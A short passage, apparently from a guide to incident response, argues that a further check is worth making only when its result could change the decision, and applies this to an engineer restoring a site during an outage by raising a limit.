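Another check is worth doing only if its result could change the decision and waiting for it would do less harm than the mistake it might prevent. At 14:20, with customers still seeing errors, the engineer should spend a minute confirming that the limit changed and then raise it. The remaining checks can wait until the site is back up.
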